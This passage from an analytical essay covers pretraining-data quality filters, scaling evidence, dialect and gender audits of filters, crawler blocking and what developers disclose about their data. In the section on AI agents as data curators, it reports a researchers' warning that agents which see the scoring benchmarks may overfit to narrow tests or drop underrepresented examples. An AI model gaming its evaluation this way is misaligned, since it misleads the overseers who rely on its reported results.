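Rules like these catch pages that are plainly broken. To rank the rest, developers often build a quality filter in four steps:

1. They collect examples of good text.
2. They take a sample of ordinary web pages for contrast.
3. They train a classifier to tell the two apart.
4. They score the pages in the pool with the classifier and keep those above a threshold.

The classifier doesn't learn whether a text is accurate or well written, only what distinguishes one set of documents from the other. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, explain that an ideal classifier would give a page $x$ the score

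$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{good}}(x)}{p_{\text{good}}(x) + p_{\text{web}}(x)}$$

where $p_{\text{good}}(x)$ is the probability of such a page among the good examples and $p_{\text{web}}(x)$ is its probability in the web sample. Suppose that recipes make up 10 percent of both sets. They score 0.5. Chemistry tutorials make up only 1 percent of the good examples but 0.1 percent of the web sample, so they score about 0.91. The filter would keep the tutorials first, even though the good examples include ten times as many recipes.

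This helps to explain a result from Nait Saada and colleagues, who trained models with 350 million parameters on web text filtered using several different sets of good examples. Stricter filters generally improved accuracy on ARC-Easy, a benchmark of school science questions, but often made the models worse at predicting the good examples themselves. With two of the sets, models trained on the most strictly filtered text were worse at predicting the examples than a model trained on the whole web collection. The filter seems to help mainly by discarding noise, not by finding text that resembles the good examples.

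The best ARC-Easy scores came from a filter that used ARC-Easy itself as its good examples. This weakens the usual defence of a filter, that it raises benchmark scores. A developer can accidentally get the same effect by choosing good examples that resemble the test.

Outsiders can try some of these filters. Ettinger and colleagues published their quality classifier, so a blogger can download it and score a post. The score alone won't show whether the post would have been included, because that also depends on the other pages on its topic.

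### What counts as good text

Developers have used very different material as their model of good text:

| Corpus or model | Model of good text |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Pages linked from Reddit posts with at least 3 karma |
| GPT-3 | Those pages, Wikipedia and books |
| LLaMA | Wikipedia |
| DCLM-Baseline | ELI5 and OpenHermes |
| Olmo 3 | ELI5, OpenHermes, UltraChat and WildChat |
| FineWeb-Edu | Pages that a language model rated as educational |

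Karma is a score based on other users' votes. GPT-2's developers used the linked pages directly, without a classifier. DCLM-Baseline is a heavily filtered English corpus from a research project on data selection. ELI5 comes from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where people ask for simple explanations. OpenHermes and UltraChat consist mostly of AI-written answers and conversations, and WildChat contains real conversations with ChatGPT.

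The early filters in this table relied on text that people had recommended, edited or published, while the later ones rely largely on text that AI models wrote or rated. A filter like Olmo 3's probably favours pages that read like a helpful answer to a question, so a sermon or a court transcript could score badly even if it were excellent of its kind.

To build FineWeb-Edu, its developers had Llama 3 70B rate web pages for educational value from 0 to 5, according to *EngGPT2* (2026), which describes an Italian model trained partly on this corpus. They then used 450,000 of these ratings to train a much smaller model, which scored the rest of FineWeb. They kept pages that scored at least 3 because that threshold gave the best average on their benchmarks.

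This left 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. *GneissWeb* (2025) notes that a threshold of 2 would have left 5.4 trillion. A one-point difference on a scale that a language model applied therefore changes the size of the corpus by a factor of about four.

Educational value is only one possible meaning of quality. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) describes a German corpus for which Llama 3.3 70B rated 500,000 pages separately for coherence, information value and educational quality. The strictest version includes only pages with the highest possible score for coherence and information value and at least 3 for educational quality. Smaller models scored the full collection using only the first 1,024 tokens of each page, so a long article could fail because of a slow introduction.

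Whether a filter helps also depends on what earlier filters have removed. In *AutoData*, Meng, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) tested several filters on ClimbMix, a corpus of 400 billion tokens that Nvidia had already selected from Common Crawl. With each method, they chose about 2.6 percent of the documents and trained models on them. Their largest model did worse when a DCLM-style classifier chose the documents than when they were chosen at random, averaging 24.7 rather than 26.1 across 22 tasks, on a scale where 0 means guessing and 100 is perfect.

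### The evidence on size

Penedo and colleagues trained models of the same size on equal amounts of text. The models trained on FineWeb-Edu, a filtered corpus, did much better on tests of knowledge and reasoning than those trained on FineWeb, which is more than ten times as large. Such experiments seem to refute Peter Norvig of Google, who had said that with enough data, even the worst algorithm does far better than anything trained on a smaller data set. MIT Technology Review's *With Big Data Comes Big Responsibilities* contrasted his claim with boyd and Crawford's essay.

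Other teams report similar results. *Dolma* (2024), which describes an earlier corpus from the makers of Olmo, shows that each added layer of filtering improved a model with 1.2 billion parameters. In *FLUX* (2026), a standard set of filters removed 44.8 percent of the tokens and still raised a small model's average score. FLUX's developers considered this a heavy loss because the filters discarded good passages along with the bad pages that contained them. They prefer to delete bad lines and keep the rest of the page.

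But an experiment with equal training compute doesn't really test whether more data is better. Penedo and colleagues trained most of their test models on about 28 billion tokens, and even the longest runs used only 350 billion. No model came close to using up either corpus, so the experiment compared equal amounts of typical and selected text. It shows that selection helps, but a larger corpus has an advantage only if the model trains long enough to run out of the smaller one.

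Developers sometimes run out of text that passes their filters. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reports training small models on 103 billion tokens of filtered text. In most languages, the researchers used each token at most twice. For Arabic, they needed five copies of the filtered text when the filter kept only the best 20 percent, and ten when it kept 10 percent.

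English text runs short at a larger scale. DCLM-Baseline has about 3.8 trillion tokens. A model with a trillion parameters would need about 20 trillion, by the common rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter. Repeating text helps less after about four passes, and four passes over DCLM-Baseline provide only about 15 trillion tokens.

A developer with more computing power should therefore filter less. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) estimates by how much. For one pool of web text that had already passed basic rules, the best percentage to keep was roughly

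$$F = 0.006 \times C^{0.14}$$

where $C$ is the number of operations used in training. At $10^{23}$ operations, this comes to about 10 percent. Ten times as much computing raises the best share by a factor of about 1.4. For another pool the factor was about 1.8, and the best share at $10^{23}$ operations was 30 percent. No single threshold is right for every model, even if everyone agrees on what good text is.

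### Training on everything

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested the extreme case of this idea, which is to use no filter at all. They drew a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions. The loosest filter only required a couple of common English words and kept half of the tokens. The strictest, the full DCLM recipe, kept 2.1 percent. They trained models of many sizes on each version until the models stopped improving or the computing budget ran out.

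They measured how well each model predicted text from three other collections, all mainly clean English prose. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better with most of the filtered versions than with the unfiltered sample, however long it trained. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better with the unfiltered sample than with any of the five filtered versions. This is surprising because the test was on English, and an English filter would have removed more than 70 percent of the unfiltered sample.

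Mohri and colleagues also added junk to the sample, such as web pages with their words in random order. Small models did worse, but a model with 330 million parameters eventually did better with most of these mixtures than without the junk. A shuffled page about France still puts "Paris" near "France", and a large enough model can learn from that. Mohri and colleagues suspect that a large model can also handle bad text separately from good text, so that the bad text doesn't interfere with the good.

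However, they expect that a model trained on enough copies of the false sentence "The capital of France is Copenhagen" would learn the wrong capital. To see how common such errors are, they had a language model compare web pages with the answers to benchmark questions in four subjects, including astronomy and world religions. Pages that supported the right answer outnumbered those that contradicted it by more than ten to one. This is reassuring about textbook facts, but it offers little evidence about subjects on which the web is often wrong, such as miracle cures.

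The result doesn't mean developers should stop filtering now, because larger samples needed more training before the unfiltered version did better. A model with a billion parameters needed about one pass over the sample of 670 million tokens, but ten passes over a sample of 10 billion. From this trend, Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all 240 trillion tokens in their source would beat using the second-strictest filter, which keeps 13 percent of the text, only at around $10^{30}$ operations, about 2,000 times their figure for the largest training runs so far. The estimate could be far off, because they extrapolated from samples at most one 24,000th the size of the full collection.

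Their source also ends before 2023, so it contains little AI-generated text, and they don't know whether such text would change the result. They didn't study the later stages of training either.

Data for those later stages can show the same pattern, though. *FineVision* (Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues, 2025) collected 24 million examples for training models to answer questions about images. AI models rated the examples on four scales, including relevance and formatting, but models trained on the broad collection did better than those trained on data filtered aggressively by these ratings.

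The claim that bigger data are not always better data is therefore right about most training today, because computing power is limited and selected text makes better use of it. Norvig's view may prove right for pretraining at a scale nobody has yet reached. Neither result resolves boyd and Crawford's original worry about samples. An unfiltered crawl still omits everything the crawler never fetched, and a model can become very good at predicting English prose without learning anything about people who don't appear in it.

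### AI agents as curators

Choosing a filter takes a lot of trial and error, and AI agents can now do much of it. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) had coding agents choose 10,000 examples from a collection of 665,000 for teaching a model to answer questions about images. After each attempt, a fixed program trained the model on the chosen examples, tested it on eight benchmarks and returned the scores to the agent. A session usually had ten of these rounds.

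Training on all 665,000 examples raised the model's average score from 28.8 to 37.1. Kang and colleagues report how much of that gain each smaller set recovered:

| Training examples | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|
| 10,000 at random | 37% |
| 10,000 chosen by Claude Code | 59% |
| 10,000 chosen by Claude Code, adapting published methods | 63% |
| 10,000 chosen and rewritten by Claude Code | up to 71% |
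| 100,000 at random | 59% |
| 200,000 at random | 63% |

Training on 10,000 examples chosen by an agent worked about as well as training on 100,000 random ones, which is good evidence for selection. But no selection matched the full set, which also required far more training, so the experiment supports Norvig's argument for more data as well.

The 71 percent figure comes from the best of several tests in which the agent also had another AI model rewrite the examples, so some of the gain may come from that model's knowledge. With a different rewriting model, the agent reached only 58 percent, even after more rounds. The best single session without rewriting scored 34.9 points, or about 73 percent of the gain, but that was a lucky session, and its method averaged 63 percent.

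The agents also saw their scores on the benchmarks that decided the final result, and each session's result was the score from its best round. Some of the improvement may therefore be specific to those eight tests. Kang and colleagues warn that agents could optimise for narrow tests or remove underrepresented examples if nobody reviews their choices. A newer benchmark, *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), requires agents to improve a model in several fields at once and uses separate tests to check whether the improvement carries over.

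On their own, the agents mostly adjusted how many examples to take from each source, and some just tried a different random seed. They did better when the instructions required them to adapt a published method in every round. In the best session, an agent selected the examples that were hardest for the model, then dropped the very hardest, which were likely to be errors.

In a second task, Kang and colleagues had an agent filter captioned images for pretraining a model that links pictures to text. Here the selected data had an average score of 0.166, higher than the full set at 0.134 and the best filter designed by people at 0.147.

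For language models, Meng and colleagues let agents search for rules to select text from ClimbMix. The agents wrote 1,200 candidate rules, and a program tested each one by training very small models. One of the two winning rules works like this:

1. It takes a third of the documents at random.
2. It divides other randomly drawn documents into groups of three.
3. It scores each document for varied wording, predictability and typical length, and gives less credit for predictable text if the wording is repetitive.
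4. It adjusts the scores so that common topics don't crowd out rare ones, and adds some random noise.
5. It keeps the best document in each group.

The other winning rule takes half of its documents at random. Both rules combine a mild preference for quality with a broad sample, which suits a corpus that Nvidia had already filtered.

The gains over random selection were small. With the largest model, the better rule scored 27.3 on the 22 tasks, compared with 26.1 for random selection, and results varied by about a point between runs. On a second measure, how well the model predicted unseen text from ClimbMix, random selection was slightly better at that size. This measure favors random selection because a random sample of ClimbMix resembles the rest of the dataset.

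Agents like these make it harder to say who decided which documents to keep. In Meng and colleagues' search, no person wrote the winning rule or needed to understand it, but people supplied the pool of documents, the features a rule could use and the score it had to improve.

### What the running cases disclose

OpenAI writes that it "curated and filtered" the text for GPT-6 Astra "for quality and safety", and uses similar words for images, audio and video. It doesn't define quality, give a threshold or say how much it discarded. Its most specific rule is to use a US government list of markets known for copyright infringement as one signal when deciding which sites to exclude.

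OpenAI writes in the field on illegal content that its measures "may include" keyword rules, hash-matching and classifiers. Hash-matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files, so it can catch copies but not new material.

"Safety" could also mean removing legal but dangerous knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) studies filters that remove a chosen subject from a corpus, and finds that stricter filters also make the model worse at everything else. A developer has to decide how much general ability to give up, but OpenAI's summary doesn't mention this decision.

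Anthropic discloses even less about Claude Opus 5. Its summary contains nothing about quality filters. On illegal content, it lists "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking" without explaining what these involve. This is a guess, but Anthropic very probably filters for quality, since every well-documented developer of large models does. The EU form has no question about such filters for either company to answer.

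Readers can find out what the Apertus developers treated as good text. The technical report on the first Apertus models names the filtered datasets the developers used, including FineWeb-Edu and another version of FineWeb selected for structured, knowledge-rich pages. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025) explains that for some languages other than English, they took the top third of FineWeb-2 by quality score. It also describes a searchable index of the data from the first phase of pretraining.

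The developers then removed toxic text with classifiers for nine languages. They skipped this step for text in less common languages and for some of the educational data, which they assumed the earlier filter had already cleared of toxic text. Anyone can test that assumption by running the published classifiers on the educational data.

Xu and colleagues kept these text filters for Apertus 1.5. For images and audio, they mostly relied on filtering by each dataset's publishers, so a reader has to look up every dataset separately to learn how it was filtered.

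| Part of the question | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 | Apertus 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the developer filtered for quality | Stated | Unanswered | Checkable |
| Model of good text | Unanswered | Unanswered | Checkable |
| Thresholds and share kept | Unanswered | Unanswered | Checkable for most text |
| Filters for illegal or toxic material | Stated in part | Stated in part | Checkable for toxic text |
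| Whether more data made the model better | Unanswered | Unanswered | Unanswered |

Answering the last question would require comparing versions of the same model trained on different amounts of data. OpenAI and Anthropic may well have made such comparisons, but their summaries don't include any.

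## Who and what is left out

Filters account for only some of what a corpus lacks. Exclusion, the absence of people, languages or subjects from a corpus, can arise at four stages, and each requires different evidence:

| Stage | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Never online | A language that people speak but seldom write | Sources outside the web, such as censuses and sound archives |
| Never crawled | A small site that few others link to | The crawler's index and an independent list of sites |
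| Withheld by the site | A newspaper that bars AI crawlers | The site's robots.txt file at the time of the crawl |
| Removed by a filter | A page with a forbidden word | The pool before and after the filter |

A corpus may contain very little Breton because few people write it online, the crawler missed their sites, the site owners blocked the crawler, or a filter discarded the pages. A developer could fix the filter quite easily, but that wouldn't add conversations that were never written down.

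To find pages that a crawler missed, researchers need an independent list of sites. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) compares a billion tokens from a 2025 Common Crawl release with the million sites that Chrome users visit most. It finds a similar range of languages and subjects in both, though Common Crawl had less adult material and more German. But a list of popular sites can't show whether the crawler misses small ones, and a broad category such as "Education" could hide the absence of a whole community.

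### Measuring what a filter removes

For the last stage, the basic measure is the retention rate. For a group $g$, it is

$$r_g = \frac{k_g}{n_g}$$

where $n_g$ is the number of the group's documents in the pool and $k_g$ is the number that the filter keeps.

In an invented example, a pool contains 1,000,000 documents in standard English and 10,000 in a dialect. A filter keeps 30 percent of the standard documents and 15 percent of the dialect ones, which leaves 300,000 and 1,500. The dialect's share falls from 0.99 percent to 0.50 percent. A second filter with the same retention rates would halve the share again, to about 0.25 percent.

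Nobody could discover this from the finished corpus alone, because a corpus with 0.50 percent dialect text might also come from a pool with the same percentage and a filter that treated both groups alike.

Web pages are rarely labeled by dialect, so auditors use a program to detect it, which is difficult when the dialect is rare. Suppose the detector finds 90 percent of the dialect documents and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. In the pool above, it flags 9,000 dialect documents and 10,000 standard ones, so only about 47 percent of the flagged documents are in the dialect.

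These false alarms distort the retention rate too. If the filter treats the 10,000 wrongly flagged documents like other standard documents, it keeps 3,000 of them, along with 1,350 of the 9,000 real dialect documents. The auditor would then calculate a retention rate of 23 percent for the "dialect" documents instead of 15 percent, and would miss about half of the gap between the groups. If the detector instead mistakes spam for dialect and the filter correctly removes the spam, the filter will look more biased than it is.

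### The first audits

C4, the older corpus whose punctuation rule the FineWeb team tested, also removes every page that contains a word from a block list of mostly sexual words. Outsiders can get the corpus with and without this filter, so they can calculate retention rates.

In 2021, Jesse Dodge and colleagues found that the block list used to filter C4, a dataset of web text, removed 42 percent of documents in African American-aligned English and 32 percent in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 percent in White-aligned English. It also removed harmless pages by or about gay and lesbian people, because the filter matched words without regard to context.

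For *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Suchin Gururangan and colleagues built a classifier like the one used to filter GPT-3's training data and ran it on articles from American high school newspapers. The classifier gave higher scores to newspapers from larger schools in richer, better educated and more urban areas. Differences in genre couldn't explain much of this result, since the articles were all of one kind. The classifier's scores also didn't match other plausible signs of quality, such as the factual reliability of news sources or literary prizes.

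### African American Language in open corpora

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) studied a wider range of corpora and newer filters in *Data Caricatures*. They looked for African American Language (AAL), a variety of English with its own grammar that many African Americans speak. For example, "He be driving" describes a habit, and "He at home" leaves out the verb.

The team ran a detector on 12 open corpora. These are some of the results:

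| Corpus | Documents that the detector classed as AAL |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | 0.18% |
| Dolma | 0.12% |
| C4 without its block list | 0.11% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| RedPajama | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

RedPajama-v2 has the lightest filtering in the table, and FineWeb-Edu has some of the strictest. Judging by the figures, FineWeb-Edu's educational filter kept AAL documents from FineWeb only about one-thirtieth as often as other documents. We should expect some gap from a filter that looks for teaching material, but a developer who trains mainly on FineWeb-Edu will have almost no AAL in the corpus.

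In C4, the detector flagged 447,032 documents before block-list filtering and 280,604 after it, so about 63 percent of the flagged documents remained, compared with 92 percent of all documents. This roughly agrees with the 2021 result, but both teams used the same detector, so both results would share its errors.

Those errors are large. Three native speakers of AAL who had studied linguistics or computational linguistics read 1,054 of the texts. They found features of AAL in 44.7 percent of the texts to which the detector had given a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23 percent of those it had scored above 0.9. When the results are weighted by the number of C4 documents in each band, the detector was right about 42 percent of the time, a little worse than the one in the invented example. Its developers had trained it on tweets, and when it was run on web pages, it often flagged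 lists of search terms and names of rappers such as Lil Wayne.

Even the documents with real features of AAL often weren't typical of it. The reviewers thought that 51 percent of those in C4 probably weren't written by native speakers, and some were posts in which companies imitated the style. About 12 percent of the documents the detector flagged in C4 shared a sequence of eight tokens with hip-hop lyrics. The block list also changed the mix of grammatical features. Leaving out "is" or "are" was the most common feature before the list was applied, but became much less prominent afterwards.

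Deas and colleagues conclude that African American Language (AAL) is underrepresented in every corpus relative to the US population. That is very likely true, but population isn't a good basis for comparison, because many AAL speakers write mainstream English online and the detector would classify those pages as mainstream.

To test newer filters, the team took pages from RedPajama-v2 that the detector had confidently classed as AAL and an equal number that it had classed as White Mainstream English. It ran 16 filters for language, toxicity and quality on both sets. The filters use different scales, so the team converted each score $x$ to

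$$z = \frac{x - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

and compared the averages. Thirteen of the 16 filters gave the AAL pages lower scores. Two of the three exceptions had used Wikipedia as their model of good text.

Average scores don't show how many pages a filter would keep, though. If a developer discards only the lowest-scoring 1 percent of pages, a gap between the averages may affect very few documents, but with a strict threshold the same gap could remove many. The sample is also doubtful, because the team accepted pages with a probability of at least 0.8, and the reviewers had found AAL in less than a third of such pages in C4. If the pages from RedPajama-v2 are similar, many of them may be keyword lists that a good filter should reject.

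The team also tried the filters on transcribed conversations, tweets and hip-hop lyrics. This test had no mainstream English for comparison, so it doesn't show whether the filters are fair. Most filters gave their highest ratings to the conversations, which are the closest to everyday speech, but such transcripts are scarce online. Deas and colleagues suspect that the choice of sources affects AAL more than the filters do. If so, much of the loss happens at the first of the four stages.

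### Filters and the people whom pages mention

A corpus can also leave people out as subjects. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, took five samples of about 100,000 English documents each from a Common Crawl release and looked up the people named in them in Wikidata, a public database. They sorted the people by gender and by whether they were "Western" or "post-colonial", a group that includes Western minorities such as African Americans. Then they applied seven filters and counted the mentions that each one removed. The table shows five of them:

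| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's block list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase, a list of slurs | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Quality filter modelled on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality filter modelled on Reddit links | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

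Stranisci and Hardmeier emphasise that most filters for harmful text removed mentions of women at higher rates than mentions of men, but this has a tiny effect on women's share of the corpus. Women made up 21.5 percent of the mentions before any filter. C4's block list, the most severe of the harm filters, would lower this to 21.2 percent. The quality filter modelled on Reddit links would raise it to 24.7 percent, because it removed far more mentions of men. Women are scarce in these samples mainly because the web pages, or the database, already had nearly four men for every woman.

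The figures cover only people the program could find in Wikidata, so private individuals don't appear. They also contain no information about who wrote the pages.

Harm filters differ a lot in what they catch. C4's list mainly matched words for sex and the body. Matches for the Hatebase list included "slave" and "married to", so filtering with it could remove a history of slavery or a wedding announcement. Another classifier, profanity-check, flagged only 35.8 percent of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged.

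*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compares four such filters with three guardrails. A guardrail is a model that checks users' requests and a chatbot's answers, so it can suppress a subject even if the corpus contains plenty about it. The study used English sentences from Common Crawl, grouped by the gender or region of the people they mentioned.

C4's block list flagged 76.8 percent of sentences about transgender people and 48.5 percent of those about cisgender people. It flagged 61.4 percent of sentences about women and 47.3 percent of those about men. All three guardrails also flagged sentences about transgender people about 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as those about cisgender people.

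These percentages are much higher than the earlier ones because they cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged. This makes them unreliable for comparing how a filter treats different groups. For example, the block list might flag 1 percent of all sentences about each group, while the other filters flag a further 1 percent of the sentences about cisgender people but only 0.3 percent of those about transgender people. The block list would then account for 50 percent of the flagged sentences about cisgender people and 77 percent of those about transgender people, close to the reported figures, even though it flagged both groups at the same rate. The Hatebase list did flag transgender people less often. The team would need the rates among all sentences to tell whether the block list treats the groups differently.

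The most extreme result is for Central Americans. Among the flagged sentences mentioning them, the block list matched 99.3 percent and Llama-Guard, Meta's guardrail, rejected 95.9 percent. Rates so close to 100 percent could come from near-identical adverts. The team's margins of error for each group wouldn't reveal this because they assume that every sentence is independent.

Two linguistics students also read 500 sentences and decided which they would remove. They would have kept 88.5 percent of what the filters flagged and 91.3 percent of what the guardrails flagged. One sentence flagged by Dolma's classifier explained how doctors examine a wart. The sample was chosen to include many cases on which the systems disagreed, so the percentages aren't error rates for the filters in normal use. The students' reasons also conflicted. They wanted to remove some adverts for sex work for treating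 women as commodities, but keep others so that sex workers would remain visible.

### The case for filtering

A lower retention rate doesn't prove that a filter is unfair, because one group's pages may include more spam or abuse. Among the Western women mentioned in sentences that the harm filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor. Restoring all of those sentences would increase the share of women mainly by adding pornography.

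Without filters for harmful text, a developer would have to rely on quality filters, which aren't designed to remove it. The one modelled on Wikipedia kept at least 90 percent of the sentences that the harm filters flagged. C4's block list did partly work as intended. Deas and colleagues report that it removed many texts that the native speakers considered stereotyped or unfit for a language model to produce, although they rarely agreed with one another on these two points.

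Removing toxic text from training data makes a model less likely to produce such text but somewhat less capable overall, as Stranisci and colleagues note from earlier research. It can also make the model worse at recognising abuse, which matters if someone wants to use it to moderate content.

But a model that has seen little of a group's language may serve that group badly. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (Smith, Deng and colleagues, 2025) counts it as a harm when some people need extra effort to get the same result from a system. None of the three recent audits trained a model on the filtered text, so they can't show how much worse the service becomes. Groups also don't always want more of their text included. Deas and colleagues cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that answered in mainstream English. But those users might still want to be understood when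 they write in AAL, which requires a model to have learned from it.

A fairer test of a filter would compare similar documents. Reviewers could read a random sample of the pool, without knowing which pages the filter had kept, and mark the ones they would keep. If the filter retains 80 percent of the good pages in mainstream English but only 50 percent of the good pages in AAL, spam can't explain the difference. The reviewers would need to include speakers of AAL, and someone would have to pay them to read many low-quality pages.

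Developers can also set retention rates directly, as the Apertus team did when it kept the top third of pages in each of several languages. A single threshold across all languages might have removed nearly everything in some of them. The same method would work for dialects if detectors were more accurate.

### News sites that block crawlers

Site owners may change the balance of a corpus without intending to. In September 2025, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti read the robots.txt files of 3,668 news outlets that the website Media Bias/Fact Check had rated. They counted how many barred GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler:

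| Rating | Share that barred GPTBot |
|---|---|
| Politically neutral | 58.0% |
| Left-leaning | 19.6% |
| Right-leaning | 4.1% |
| High factual reporting | 55.4% |
| Mixed factual reporting | 8.4% |
| Low factual reporting | 3.7% |

A developer who obeys these files will collect less from the more reliable outlets unless it makes other arrangements with them. *Le Monde*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* let OpenAI's crawlers in while excluding others, apparently because of licensing deals. The skew may therefore be greater for developers who can't afford such deals.

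Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also examined 15,200 sites for which other researchers had measured the audience's politics. Those researchers matched Twitter accounts to US voter records and recorded which sites Democrats and Republicans shared. Among sites with a balanced audience, 18.5 percent blocked GPTBot, compared with about 7 percent of sites with a strongly partisan audience on either side. In September 2022, before many sites began blocking AI crawlers, the two groups blocked Common Crawl's crawler at similar rates, 2.6 and 3.0 percent.

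Between 2020 and 2025, the share of FineWeb tokens from strongly partisan sites (presumably as a share of tokens from sites with a known audience) rose from 27.7 to 31.0 percent. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti don't claim that blocking caused this, but a rough calculation shows that it could have. If blocked sites disappear from the crawl and all sites supply equal amounts of text, the crawl retains about 93 percent of the partisan text and 81.5 percent of the rest, which raises the partisan share from 27.7 to 30.4 percent.

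The match could be a coincidence, since large sites count for more than small ones and publishers' output also changed over those five years. The increases in partisan text reported in the paper's discussion are also several times larger than those in its results, with no explanation.

"Partisan" here also describes a site's audience, not its content. The word pairs most typical of the left-leaning sites included "grants" with "NIH", the US medical research agency, and "student" with "Yale". A university's website may count as strongly partisan simply because more Democrats share links to it. Adding text from such sites wouldn't necessarily make a corpus more extreme.

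The researchers thought blocking might lower the educational quality of web text, but found no sign of this. The share of FineWeb that would pass the FineWeb-Edu threshold averaged 8.3 percent before 2022 and 9.7 percent afterwards.

Blocking has a larger effect if a developer also applies it to pages collected before the block. More than 20 percent of the FineWeb-Edu tokens that Common Crawl collected before 2024 came from sites that now bar its crawler. The Apertus developers removed such pages, using robots.txt files from January 2025, so their corpus may have lost more mainstream journalism than one that kept them.

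### What the running cases disclose about languages

In the languages field of the EU form for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI lists English, the official EU languages as a group, and "other languages from around the world". OpenAI used the same sentence for GPT-5.2, whose data ended about a year earlier. A reader can't tell whether the balance of languages changed between the two models, or whether the data for GPT-6 Astra includes any Breton.

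OpenAI adds in another field that it generates synthetic data for languages in which specialised training data is scarce. This could make the model more useful to speakers of those languages, but a language's share of the corpus could also grow without any new text by its speakers.

Anthropic names seven languages in describing the training data for Claude Opus 5. It gives English, Chinese, French and Spanish as examples of languages with many speakers, and Basque, Breton and Korean as examples of "comparably lower volumes", which could mean fewer speakers or less text. Korean has tens of millions of speakers and Breton has a few hundred thousand at most, so the corpus presumably contains far more Korean than Breton, but Anthropic gives no amounts.

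The Swiss National AI Institute reports more than 1,000 languages for Apertus 1.5. It counts 1,782 pairs of language and script, because people write some languages in more than one alphabet. According to Public AI's *With love, from Switzerland* (2025), 40 percent of the data for the first version was not in English.

Despite these totals, some languages have little text. The institute writes that the amount for each language follows its natural frequency on the web, so languages that are rare online are also rare in the corpus. The institute doesn't list the languages on the form, and AIAL suggested for the first version that it at least mention which EU languages the data covers. But anyone can look up the languages in FineWeb-2 and count the documents in each.

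All three answers are about languages, in line with the form's instructions. A developer could fill in the field correctly even if its corpus contained trillions of tokens of English and no AAL.

### Why audits need the unfiltered pool

Deas and colleagues could calculate a retention rate for C4 because they had the pages that its block list removed. Stranisci and his co-authors ran public filters on raw pages from Common Crawl. Outsiders have neither the unfiltered data nor the filters for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. They can test published filters that may resemble the companies' own, but the results could be wrong for either model, since harm filters often differ in what they remove.

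The pool has become harder to obtain. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that some developers released their filters and data for a time, but most now describe their filters vaguely or not at all.

A developer could calculate retention rates and publish them without releasing any documents. A table of rates for 50 languages and a few dialects would probably reveal little to a competitor. Outsiders would have to trust the figures, but they would know more than they do now.

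Most of the evidence about Apertus is public. The OSAI Index (2025) compares how open AI models are, and its entry for the first version of Apertus links to lists of the domains that the developers excluded because of robots.txt. The developers used the same list of robots.txt files for version 1.5. But many of their source datasets came already filtered, so an auditor who wants the original pool has to go back to Common Crawl.

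| Part of the question | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 | Apertus 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which languages the corpus includes | Stated in part | Stated in part | Checkable |
| Share of each language | Unanswered | Unanswered | Checkable |
| Share of each dialect | Unanswered | Unanswered | Checkable in part |
| Sites missing because of robots.txt | Unanswered | Unanswered | Checkable for most text |
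| Retention rates by group | Unanswered | Unanswered | Checkable for most text |
| What never went online | Unanswered | Unanswered | Unanswered |

Apertus is graded only "checkable in part" for dialects because dialect detectors are unreliable. An auditor can run a detector over the whole corpus to look for African American Language, but would still need native speakers to read a sample of the text it flags and a sample of the text it doesn't.

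## Context and consent

Even a page that passes every filter reaches the model without most of what surrounded it online. Its author may never have expected it to leave the site where they posted it. Context and consent are connected, because people decide what to post partly by imagining who will read it, though boyd and Crawford treated them as separate problems.

### What a page loses

A visitor to a forum thread about whether to stop taking a certain medicine can see who wrote each post and when, which member is a pharmacist, and that the third post corrects the first. A program that extracts the main text often drops names, dates and votes, and may drop the replies too if it misclassifies them as clutter. Training software then typically joins the remaining text to unrelated documents and cuts the result into blocks of equal length. If a cut falls between the first post and its correction,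 the model is never trained on the two together.

In May 2024 Google's AI search summaries suggested adding glue to pizza sauce, apparently because of an eleven-year-old joke on Reddit. That system looked up pages when someone asked a question, so the case isn't evidence about training. But if a training corpus kept only the words of the joke, a model would have even less information for recognizing it as a joke.

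Some open corpora store some of each page's context in separate fields. C4 includes each page's address and the time of the crawl, and FineWeb adds the name of the crawl and a language score. Neither has a field for the author or the intended audience. The date is when the page was crawled, so an essay written in 1998 may be dated 2021.

Developers usually leave metadata, such as a site's address, out of the text they train models on. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), Tianyu Gao and colleagues put the site's address in front of each page for most of the training. Their model, with 1.6 billion parameters, did as well as an ordinary one trained on about 50 percent more data. Developers can therefore easily restore a little context if they kept the metadata when they built the corpus.

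Restoring the author's name is harder to justify. It would help in interpreting the text and crediting the author, but OpenAI and the Apertus developers filter out personal information to protect privacy.

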